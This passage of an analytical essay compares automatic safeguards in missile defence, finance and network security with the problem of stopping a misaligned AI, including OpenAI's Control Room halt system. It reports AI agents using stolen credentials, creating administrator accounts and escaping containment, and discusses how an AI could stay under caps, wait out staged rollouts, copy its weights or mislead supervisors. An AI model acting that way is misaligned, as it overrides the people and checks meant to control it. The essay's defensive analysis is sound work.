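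The inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But a crew that believes a missile is coming has a strong reason not to wait. According to FlightGlobal, this crew was watching up to 50 objects, and the battery had destroyed an Iraqi missile the day before.

CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* lists three failures in the computer's classification, the IFF and the person who had to approve the shot. Human approval was a weak safeguard because the crew had little to go on except the classification and the missing IFF reply. A direct radio link to someone who knew which aircraft were coming home could have given them an independent source of information.

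### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before it fired. They kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at any threat the system has identified. One launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

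Hawley thinks the interceptor looked for the missile with its own seeker, found nothing and locked on to the jet, which happened to be nearby. The US military's investigation instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). On either account, several people made the same mistake as the system and nobody corrected it.

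Commanders had added a human step without making sure the people taking it knew what it did. A company could make the same mistake with a defending AI. For example, a manager might click "prepare isolation" without realising that an earlier setting lets the AI carry out anything it has prepared.

In response to the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot down.

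### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well in 2003, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The missiles were relatively slow, so the result doesn't show how Patriot would do against harder targets.

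Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over the same period, so the two shootdowns amount to a low rate of one for every 20,500 flights. They were also 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, because it made only 11. Base rates have the same effect here as on network alarms, most of which are false. When friendly flights are this numerous and engagements this few, even a low error rate per flight makes up a large share of the engagements. With 410 flights and the same error rate, the chance of losing an aircraft would have been only about 2 per cent.

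The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, poor intelligence about Iraq's forces had also led the United States to deploy more batteries than it needed. The extra batteries created more chances to mistake an aircraft for a missile. The Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the IFF system and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft.

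Much of this was foreseeable. IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the Army didn't build this into crew training. An Army briefing also acknowledged that twelve years of preparing mainly for ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft, as reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

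The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

### USS Vincennes: people misread correct data

The worst accident involving these systems happened on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, but its captain decided to fire, so requiring human approval would not have prevented the accident.

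In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, blames overload, writing that the ship's commanders were dealing with gunboats and a possible air attack at once, close to a commercial air route. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing normally, while crew members reported it descending towards them.

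Some research suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented the shootdown. A system that alerted the captain that the aircraft was climbing on an airline route could plausibly have done so. But a machine with authority to fire could still have made the same mistake if its rules had told it to fire on any approaching aircraft that ignored radio warnings, as the airliner did.

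CNA (2018), a US research organisation, concluded from recent wars that requiring a person to approve each shot doesn't remove the risk to civilians, because people under pressure often misidentify targets. Making some important decisions earlier, as the international force in Afghanistan began to do in 2009, worked better. This supports authorising responses in advance, provided people use the extra time to check where the rules could go wrong.

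### Nuclear launch and the 1983 false alarm

Governments that let machines fire interceptors have mostly refused to let them launch nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the country's leaders were dead, left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker.

The threshold rule helps explain the difference. A ship that waits may be sunk, but a country with missile submarines at sea can usually still retaliate after an attack. The country therefore loses much less by waiting, and responding to a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The case for waiting is weaker if a first strike could destroy most of a country's weapons, which is why some states have planned to launch on warning.

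On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Soviet rules required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to headquarters. Petrov thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and the system was new, so he reported a malfunction instead. The alarm was false and had been triggered by sunlight reflected off clouds.

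Petrov used knowledge that wasn't in the satellite data, and the Patriot crews had too little knowledge of that kind. Programmers could have written a rule to ignore attacks by fewer than ten missiles, but an enemy who learned of it could have fired nine. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the attack if he had reported one, so it is unclear what would have happened. The case shows that one person's judgement can stop a false alarm, but not how often other officers would have done the same.

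### US rules and Golden Dome

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The definition includes systems that a supervisor can override.

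The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Work stresses that this doesn't mean a human must approve each attack, or even supervise the weapon. Senior officials have to review new kinds of autonomous weapon, but supervised systems such as Phalanx are exempt when they provide local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

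Weapons also have to work against opponents who adapt, and to finish their attacks within the time and area that commanders intended. The 2023 version requires tests that "provide sufficient confidence" of this, while the earlier version said "ensure". An annotation published by CNAS (2023) calls the new wording a softer requirement. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argued for certifying such weapons before the military awards a contract, so that Congress can see where a system is reliable and when it is likely to fail.

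Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would make the time limit even harder to meet. The order calls for interceptors in space that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. A long-range missile's engines burn for about three to four minutes. If satellites need 45 seconds to confirm a launch and the interceptor needs two minutes to arrive, a three-minute burn leaves 15 seconds for a decision, so people would probably have to make most of that decision beforehand.

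The rules would also be harder to write than those for Phalanx, which protects a single ship. Countries and companies launch hundreds of rockets into space every year, and a system covering the whole world would have to distinguish these launches from an attack. Advance notice of launches would help, much as IFF does for aircraft. But an interceptor fired by mistake might destroy another nuclear power's rocket, and that country might see that as the start of a war.

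### What carries over to AI attackers

Two other US weapons suggest which powers are safest to delegate. CAPTOR, which the US military fielded in 1979, was a mine that sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. There were no civilians at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A later weapon, LOCAAS, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to Work, defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong target, especially in larger or longer searches.

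An AI that is allowed to disconnect laptops from its company's network for an hour resembles CAPTOR, because its task is narrow, its area is bounded, and the company can tell it which machines to leave alone. An AI that hunts a rogue AI across other people's servers is much closer to LOCAAS.

Threats are harder to recognise on a network than at sea. A missile has to fly at the ship, and physics limits how it can do so. An intruder with a stolen password can look like an employee, because the password works like a correct reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in this way at Hugging Face.

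Military opponents also study the rules. Sea-skimming missiles fly low to avoid radar. CNAS warns that enemies could exploit any autonomous weapon whose behaviour they can predict. But testing a new missile against a real Patriot battery is slow and expensive, whereas an AI attacker could try a thousand variations of an attack on a company's defences in a night.

Phalanx also only has to deal with things that fly or sail towards the ship, but a misaligned AI could combine a break-in with blackmail and false reports to the people who supervise the defence. A rule that works against each of these alone might fail against all of them together, as the Patriot crews' safeguards did when the computer, the IFF and the communications all went wrong at once.

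CNAS adds that identical machines can all make exactly the same mistake, which different people rarely do. In 2003, people could stop each Patriot battery after an error, which kept two shootdowns from becoming many. If ten thousand companies ran the same defending AI, one misleading pattern could make it disconnect healthy machines at all of them before anyone had investigated the first disconnection.

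## Finance: automatic limits, halts and payment blocks

Banks and stock exchanges let machines block payments and trades every day, whereas Patriot made only 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Financial firms have therefore had far more practice at deciding what a machine may stop without human approval. Some systems decline individual card payments, some block a broker's orders before they reach the market, and some halt trading in a share whose price moves too fast.

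### Refusing a card payment

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the terminal sends the payment details to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, partly by comparing it with the customer's usual purchases, and accepts or refuses it in under a second. The bank decides in advance how high the estimated likelihood of fraud must be for the software to refuse a payment.

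Acting this quickly means that banks regularly refuse payments from honest customers. Banks rarely publish how often this happens, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 500 of them fraudulent, and its software refuses 80 per cent of the frauds and 0.2 per cent of the honest payments. It stops 400 frauds and refuses about 2,000 honest payments, so five out of six refusals are mistakes. If each fraud would have cost $200 and each mistake costs the bank $10 in lost fees and complaints, the refusals save $80,000 a day and cost $20,000.

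The result changes if the shops' losses count too. If a shop loses $50 of profit each time an honest customer gives up and leaves, the mistakes cost about $120,000 a day in total, which is more than the refusals save. The bank sets the rule but doesn't bear most of that cost.

Mistakes in either direction are small, though, and people can often repair them. A refused customer can confirm the payment on a phone or use another card. A customer can dispute a fraudulent payment and usually get the money back. The bank can also learn from millions of past payments whether its threshold is too strict, while defenders have no past AI takeovers to learn from.

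### Checking orders before they reach the market

Some US brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, banned this in 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have placed $720 million of orders.

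The new market access rule requires a broker's software to check each order before sending it, and to block any that looks like an error or would take the customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. The broker chooses the limits and, with narrow exceptions, must control the checks itself. It must also review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

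Brokers know their own business best, but they also earn money by letting orders through. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, lists firms' common failings. Some set limits at unreasonable levels or let an exchange choose them. Others have no proper procedure to ensure that temporary increases end.

Brokers can use hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which hold it until a staff member decides whether to release it. With soft blocks, staff review only the doubtful orders. FINRA recommends that staff record their reasons and that a supervisor review them separately, which makes it harder to approve orders out of habit.

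### Knight Capital's missing limit

The market access rule had applied for about a year when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its own software. Knight was a large broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the counter that the program used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the program. On 1 August, customers' orders set off the old program, which kept trading long after it had filled them.

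In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or sound an alarm, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

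Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old program too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. As with OpenAI's third alert in July 2026, people knew something was wrong but took too long to stop it.

Knight had no firm-wide limit that automatically blocked further orders. Its unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so a limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading after roughly 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. The limit would have worked even if nobody knew what was wrong, whereas Knight's staff left the system running while they looked for the cause.

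Knight had also missed an earlier chance to fix this. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It changed the system responsible but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders too. OpenAI made a similar mistake on 5 July 2026, when it closed only the route its agents had used and then resumed the tests.

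### More than a thousand halts in one morning

Price bands stop a share's price from moving too far too quickly. US exchanges adopted them, with the SEC's approval, after share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes on 6 May 2010 and then recovered. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how they worked. For most of the day, a large company's shares could trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over roughly the last five minutes. If the best price on offer stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped everywhere for at least five minutes.

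On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy led to heavy selling as US markets opened. The price bands set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a single share. Traders normally keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need current prices for the shares in the basket.

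Many of those prices were missing that morning. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens trading in some shares partly by hand, which takes longer on volatile days. An SEC staff study, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that by 9:35 the exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its listed companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In the opening minutes, traders were offering to buy or sell over 90 per cent fewer fund shares than usual near the current price. With so few buyers, heavy selling pushed many funds' prices to the edge of their bands.

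Each halt followed its rule, but together the halts made it harder for fund prices to recover. In a submission to the SEC, market participants complained that a five-minute halt was too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some funds resumed trading and quickly halted again. The bands were also twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, which let prices fall in bigger steps than they could later rise. For example, after two falls of 10 per cent, a $100 fund is at $81 and needs five rises of 5 per cent to get back above $100.

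Meanwhile, the market-wide safeguard failed to trigger. It would have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 per cent. But the published index used the previous day's closing prices for shares that hadn't yet opened on the NYSE, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent. The shares held by the most heavily traded fund tracking the index were down 8 per cent at current prices. A market-wide halt might have given the late shares time to open.

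The trouble had other causes besides the halts. Gerig and Murphy found that the funds with the biggest jumps in trading were seven times as likely to halt as those with the smallest, so heavy selling caused many of the halts. InvestmentNews points out that the price of a fund holding Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although all the Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. In their submission, market participants also credit the bands with preventing many clearly mistaken trades, so prices might have been worse without them.

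Defending AIs could interfere with one another in a similar way. Suppose one AI isolates a suspicious server that supplies login records to the rest of a company. The AIs that protect other machines then lose the data they need to judge their own alarms, and may isolate those machines too. Each isolation might be reasonable given the data available to the AI responsible, but together they could cost the company its whole network.

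### AI agents that react alike

The halts of 2015 followed fixed rules. Since April 2025, the Bank of England has warned that AI could make traders behave more alike. If many firms use similar models and data, they are more likely to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. The Bank also thought AI might reduce this herding by giving investors more individualized strategies. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reports a separate concern that trading bots could learn that volatility is profitable and cause it on purpose.

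Suppose 100 firms use 100 different models, and each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling heavily in a given hour. The chance that 20 or more sell in the same hour is about 1 in 10 million. If all the firms use one model that reacts identically everywhere, the chance that all 100 sell in that hour is 5 per cent. Limits that have worked for years with varied traders could therefore fail soon after firms switch to similar AI.

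The Bank of England hasn't reported a market crisis caused by AI agents. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI yet, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Les Commons. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, gave a similar assessment in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* in April 2026, but warned that the risks could increase rapidly.

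By June, Breeden had raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash (*Agents of change*, 2026). Breeden said in the speech that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for everything AI agents do. Reuters treated the speech as a possible shift towards special rules for AI, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

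Further warnings came in November, when Hall said trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

The Bank is now running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of AI agents lead to herding. Security companies could run similar tests by having many copies of a defending AI protect networks that depend on one another. Most contests between AI attackers and defenders have tested one copy on one network, which can't reveal herding.

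### What carries over to a takeover attempt

Financial firms can delegate so much to machines partly because the decisions are simple. A program can compare an order with a limit or a price with a band, and anyone can later check whether it did so correctly. But no single number measures how close an AI is to taking over. Delegation in finance is also easier because a block usually directly affects only one payment, broker or share, although the August 2015 halts affected one another.

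People can also undo many of the mistakes. A halted share normally trades again within minutes, and US exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices, though most of Knight's trades stood and Knight bore the loss. Traders accept an exchange's rulings because they want to keep trading there. A misaligned AI that has copied itself to other countries has no such reason to obey, and no authority can undo the release of a virus.

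The firm-wide limit that Knight lacked carries over best to AI, because it works without anyone first diagnosing the problem. An AI developer could cap the number of outside connections its agents make, or the computing power they use, and cut them off automatically when they reach the cap. A cap on traffic might have stopped OpenAI's agents before they overloaded Artifactory in July 2026.

Such a cap would have to cover all the agents together. If 700 agents may each make 100 outside connections a day, they can make 70,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit. FINRA criticises brokers for a similar gap when they check several trading systems separately and don't add up each customer's activity across them. An AI that knows about the cap could also keep its activity just below it, which Knight's faulty program could not do. The cap works only while the agents run on machines the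 developer controls.

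## Computer security: automatic isolation, updates and shutdown

Companies needed automatic limits on their networks long before language models, because worms (programs that copy themselves between machines) spread faster than people can react. SQL Slammer, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software in January 2003, doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds, according to Hutchins's MalwareTech essay. At that pace, one infected machine becomes about 130 in a minute and almost 18,000 in two. The growth slowed once the worm's own traffic clogged the networks, but an engineer who took two minutes to respond was still too late.

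Some networks were safe from Slammer because they had installed a patch that Microsoft published six months earlier. Others had firewalls that already blocked the type of traffic the worm used, so no one had to decide to block it during the attack. Security software can now block traffic automatically when it detects an attack.

### Four automatic responses

Many companies install a small program called a sensor on every computer. It monitors which programs run and what they do, and reports to a central service. The sensor, the login system and the network equipment can carry out four responses without asking anyone. The speeds here are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements:

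| Response | Typical trigger | Speed | Harm if mistaken | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a process (a running program) | The program matches known malware or behaves like it, for instance by deleting backups | Under a second | The program stops, and its user may lose unsaved work | Restore the program and add an exception |
| Isolate a machine | A reliable alert, such as an attempt to copy passwords from memory | Seconds, if the machine is online | One employee can't work, or everyone who needs a server loses it | Reconnect the machine from the central service |
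| Disable an account | Signs of a stolen password, such as logins from two continents within an hour | Seconds for new logins, up to hours for open sessions | A person or program loses access everywhere | Enable the account again |
| Cut a network segment | One machine after another starts probing its neighbours | Seconds, if the rule is ready | Every service that crosses the cut fails | Remove the rule, sometimes by hand at the device |

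Independent figures on how often these responses act on the wrong target are hard to find. In the simulation of automatic responses described earlier, 2 of the 16 actions a day affected something harmless.

Mistakenly blocking a process usually does little damage, unless the process is part of Windows. In April 2010, an update from the security company McAfee mistook a core Windows file for a virus, and computers around the world stopped working properly. Blocking also works against only some attacks. An intruder with a stolen password can use the company's own administration tools, and blocking them would also stop the IT department from using them.

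Isolation works whichever program the intruder uses, because the sensor blocks all network traffic except its own link to the central service. Staff can still use that link to examine the machine and reconnect it. But an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to switch the sensor off, and the company then has to cut the connection at the network equipment.

Hutchins argues that employees almost never set off an alert for password theft by accident, so the alert should immediately isolate the machine and lock the account. Many companies have staff check the alert first. CrowdStrike, which sells this kind of software, has recorded an intruder copying data out within four minutes, which is enough time to disconnect a machine automatically but not for staff to discuss it first. Hutchins's main reason is that a company can always reconnect a computer, but can't reverse a ransomware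 attack on its whole network. That is persuasive for an employee's laptop, but less so for a server that a hospital needs to look up prescriptions, because disconnecting it could harm patients within the hour.

Disabling an account may leave the intruder connected. On a Windows network, a login ticket lasts ten hours by default, and servers may keep accepting it after the account is disabled. The software therefore also has to end open sessions.

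Disconnecting a whole network segment makes sense when a worm has reached too many machines to isolate one by one. It can be the hardest response to undo, because the repair may depend on the lost connection. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres. The servers that tell browsers where to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, so a safety rule took them off the internet. This also disabled tools that the engineers needed for the repair. Some had to go to the data centres in person, and the outage lasted about six hours.

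### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

Security companies keep their sensors current by automatically sending them new rules for recognising attacks. On 19 July 2024, one such update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor go first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules had no such stages, so customers who had chosen an older sensor still received the faulty file automatically if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

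CrowdStrike wanted the new rules to detect attackers who misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Four earlier rules of the same type and the 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The program that checked new rules was also written for 21 inputs. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released the first rule that required a specific value for the 21st input. The sensor read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

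In an ordinary program, the same error would probably have closed only that program. Part of CrowdStrike's sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike puts it there so that the sensor can observe every program that starts, block malicious ones, and load early enough to catch malware that starts with the computer. But loading early also meant that the faulty file could crash the machine again at every restart.

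CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Machines that connected after that were safe. Many of the others couldn't stay online long enough to receive the correction, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround. Typically, someone had to start each machine in a restricted mode, enter a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and delete the file. If this takes 15 minutes per machine, a company with 10,000 crashed machines needs 2,500 hours of work, or 25 technicians for 100 hours each. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

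By CrowdStrike's count, about 99 per cent of Windows sensors were online again by the evening of 29 July, California time. That was almost 11 days after the release, or about 200 times as long as the 78 minutes. The count includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show how many of the 8.5 million that did crash were still down.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, 2024). The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services, as Microsoft's David Weston explained in Gately's *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

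Hutchins estimates that the WannaCry worm encrypted a couple of hundred thousand computers in 2017. CrowdStrike's file disabled about 40 times as many but left their data intact.

### One defender on every machine

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops everything that depends on it. CrowdStrike's sensor was one because millions of machines ran it, it could crash any of them, and it took new rules from a single source. The same features make it useful against a fast attacker, since a defender that lacks access, coverage or quick updates will miss attacks. A defending AI with the same level of access to as many machines would create the same risk, even if its judgement was usually good.

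A company can limit the damage by using a different security product on some of its machines. A hospital could have kept its backup servers running on 19 July if they had used another company's sensor. But the hospital would have to pay for and maintain two products, and an intruder could look for the machines with the weaker one.

One of CrowdStrike's main remedies was staged rollout, in which each new rule now goes to a small group of machines and then to successively larger ones. At every stage, CrowdStrike collects data and withdraws the rule if machines crash or false alarms surge. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the affected machines, the July file would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike would very probably have noticed, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the kind of activity that the rule covered. Customers can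 now also decide when and where they receive new rules.

Staging protects much less against sabotage. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds's network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The code did nothing for up to two weeks, so a rollout over several days would have looked normal at every stage. A misaligned AI that controlled a security company's updates could wait in the same way.

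Slower updates also leave customers exposed for longer. CrowdStrike studied exploited flaws for which someone had published a working example of an attack. Attackers had used 91 per cent of these within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). But former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to more downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

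An example with invented numbers shows when to stage an update and when to send it to everyone at once. Suppose a security company protects a million machines, and 1 update in 10,000 would crash them all at a cost of $1,000 each. Sending updates to everyone at once then costs an average of $100,000 per update. Trying each update on 1 per cent of machines first cuts this to $1,000 but delays protection for the rest by a day. If an attack that day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting 10,000 machines at $5,000 each, the delay costs an average of $50,000, and staging is cheaper. If a worm is already spreading and the chance is 1 in 10, the delay costs an average of $5 million, and the company should send the update to everyone at once.

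Security companies therefore have a reason to keep a faster procedure for emergencies, even though a mistake in that procedure would do the most harm. They could make the procedure safer by having each machine discard its newest rules after two crashes in a row. Most customers would then recover from a bad update in a few minutes instead of spending days on manual repair.

### Stopping an AI at its source

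Defenders who control the machines an AI runs on can stop the AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI took five and a half hours from its third alert to its first attempt to stop the agents. In November it announced a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training, tests and data processing. By OpenAI's own measurement, it stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

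凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. A second model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in each job. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next sends a server a request to run the model, the server finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because servers store permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

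A halt that takes effect in 35 seconds is fast against an attack like the one in July. On their busiest day at Hugging Face, the agents averaged about three recorded actions in that time. But in the same 35 seconds, a model running on OpenAI's fastest service could write about 26,000 tokens, and a worm like Slammer could grow about seventeenfold.

The time limit also starts only when a person or an automated system orders the halt. In early September, people still made that decision, according to The Next Web (2026). Alerts paged researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but the decision could take about 50 times as long as the halt.

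Some of these decisions are now automated. OpenAI's training jobs stop automatically if monitoring software detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Pausing a research job is a good decision to automate because a mistaken pause mostly wastes computing time, and staff can restart the job.

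An automatic halt can also fail. On 20 September 2026, a research model got around the limits on its internet access. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers are designed not to run the models until it works again. This protection covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

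The same design could be dangerous for an AI that protects a hospital. An attacker could stop the defending AI just by disabling its control system. The hospital would need a fallback, such as simple isolation rules that keep working when the AI stops.

OpenAI's public services run on a separate system with its own procedures for taking models offline. Neither kind of halt undoes what an agent has already done. Programs the agent started on other computers keep running, and stolen passwords still work. In July, OpenAI's responders still had to remove the administrator accounts the agents had created.

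How much a halt achieves depends on where the model runs. The July agents ran on OpenAI's servers, so a halt there would have stopped every agent from giving new commands. If the agents had copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to rented servers, those copies would have run without permission from Control Room, as copies of open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 do.

The method that stopped WannaCry had a similar limitation. Before it encrypted files, the program checked whether a certain web address existed, and the encryption stopped when Hutchins registered that address. The worm is still spreading, without encrypting anything. The kill switch worked only because WannaCry's makers had included the check, and a misaligned AI trying to survive would leave such checks out of its copies.

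In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order the shutdown of a model after certain incidents, though the bill was still in committee in September. A company would have to obey, but the order wouldn't stop a copy on a hacked server abroad.

Police have occasionally changed the software on other people's computers. The malicious program Emotet had infected 1.6 million computers by January 2021, and it received updates from central servers. Police in several countries took over those servers and used them to send the infected computers a harmless replacement. This method would not work against copies of an AI that act independently, because they would have no central server to seize.

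## What people can still oversee at machine speed

At OpenAI, people could take much longer to decide on a halt than Control Room takes to carry it out. Defenders everywhere face the same dilemma, because each approval step takes time they may not have, and each step they remove gives a machine more power to do serious harm. The usual compromises are to have a person approve each action, give a person a veto, or have people write the rules beforehand, but all three leave people with less control than they appear to.

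### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command that might do damage. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent of those that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

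An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It missed only six of the 143 that testers stopped, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent. A company that added human approval to such a check would add the full delay of human review for very little extra protection.

Anthropic sells the tool and published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so an engineer responsible for a real customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

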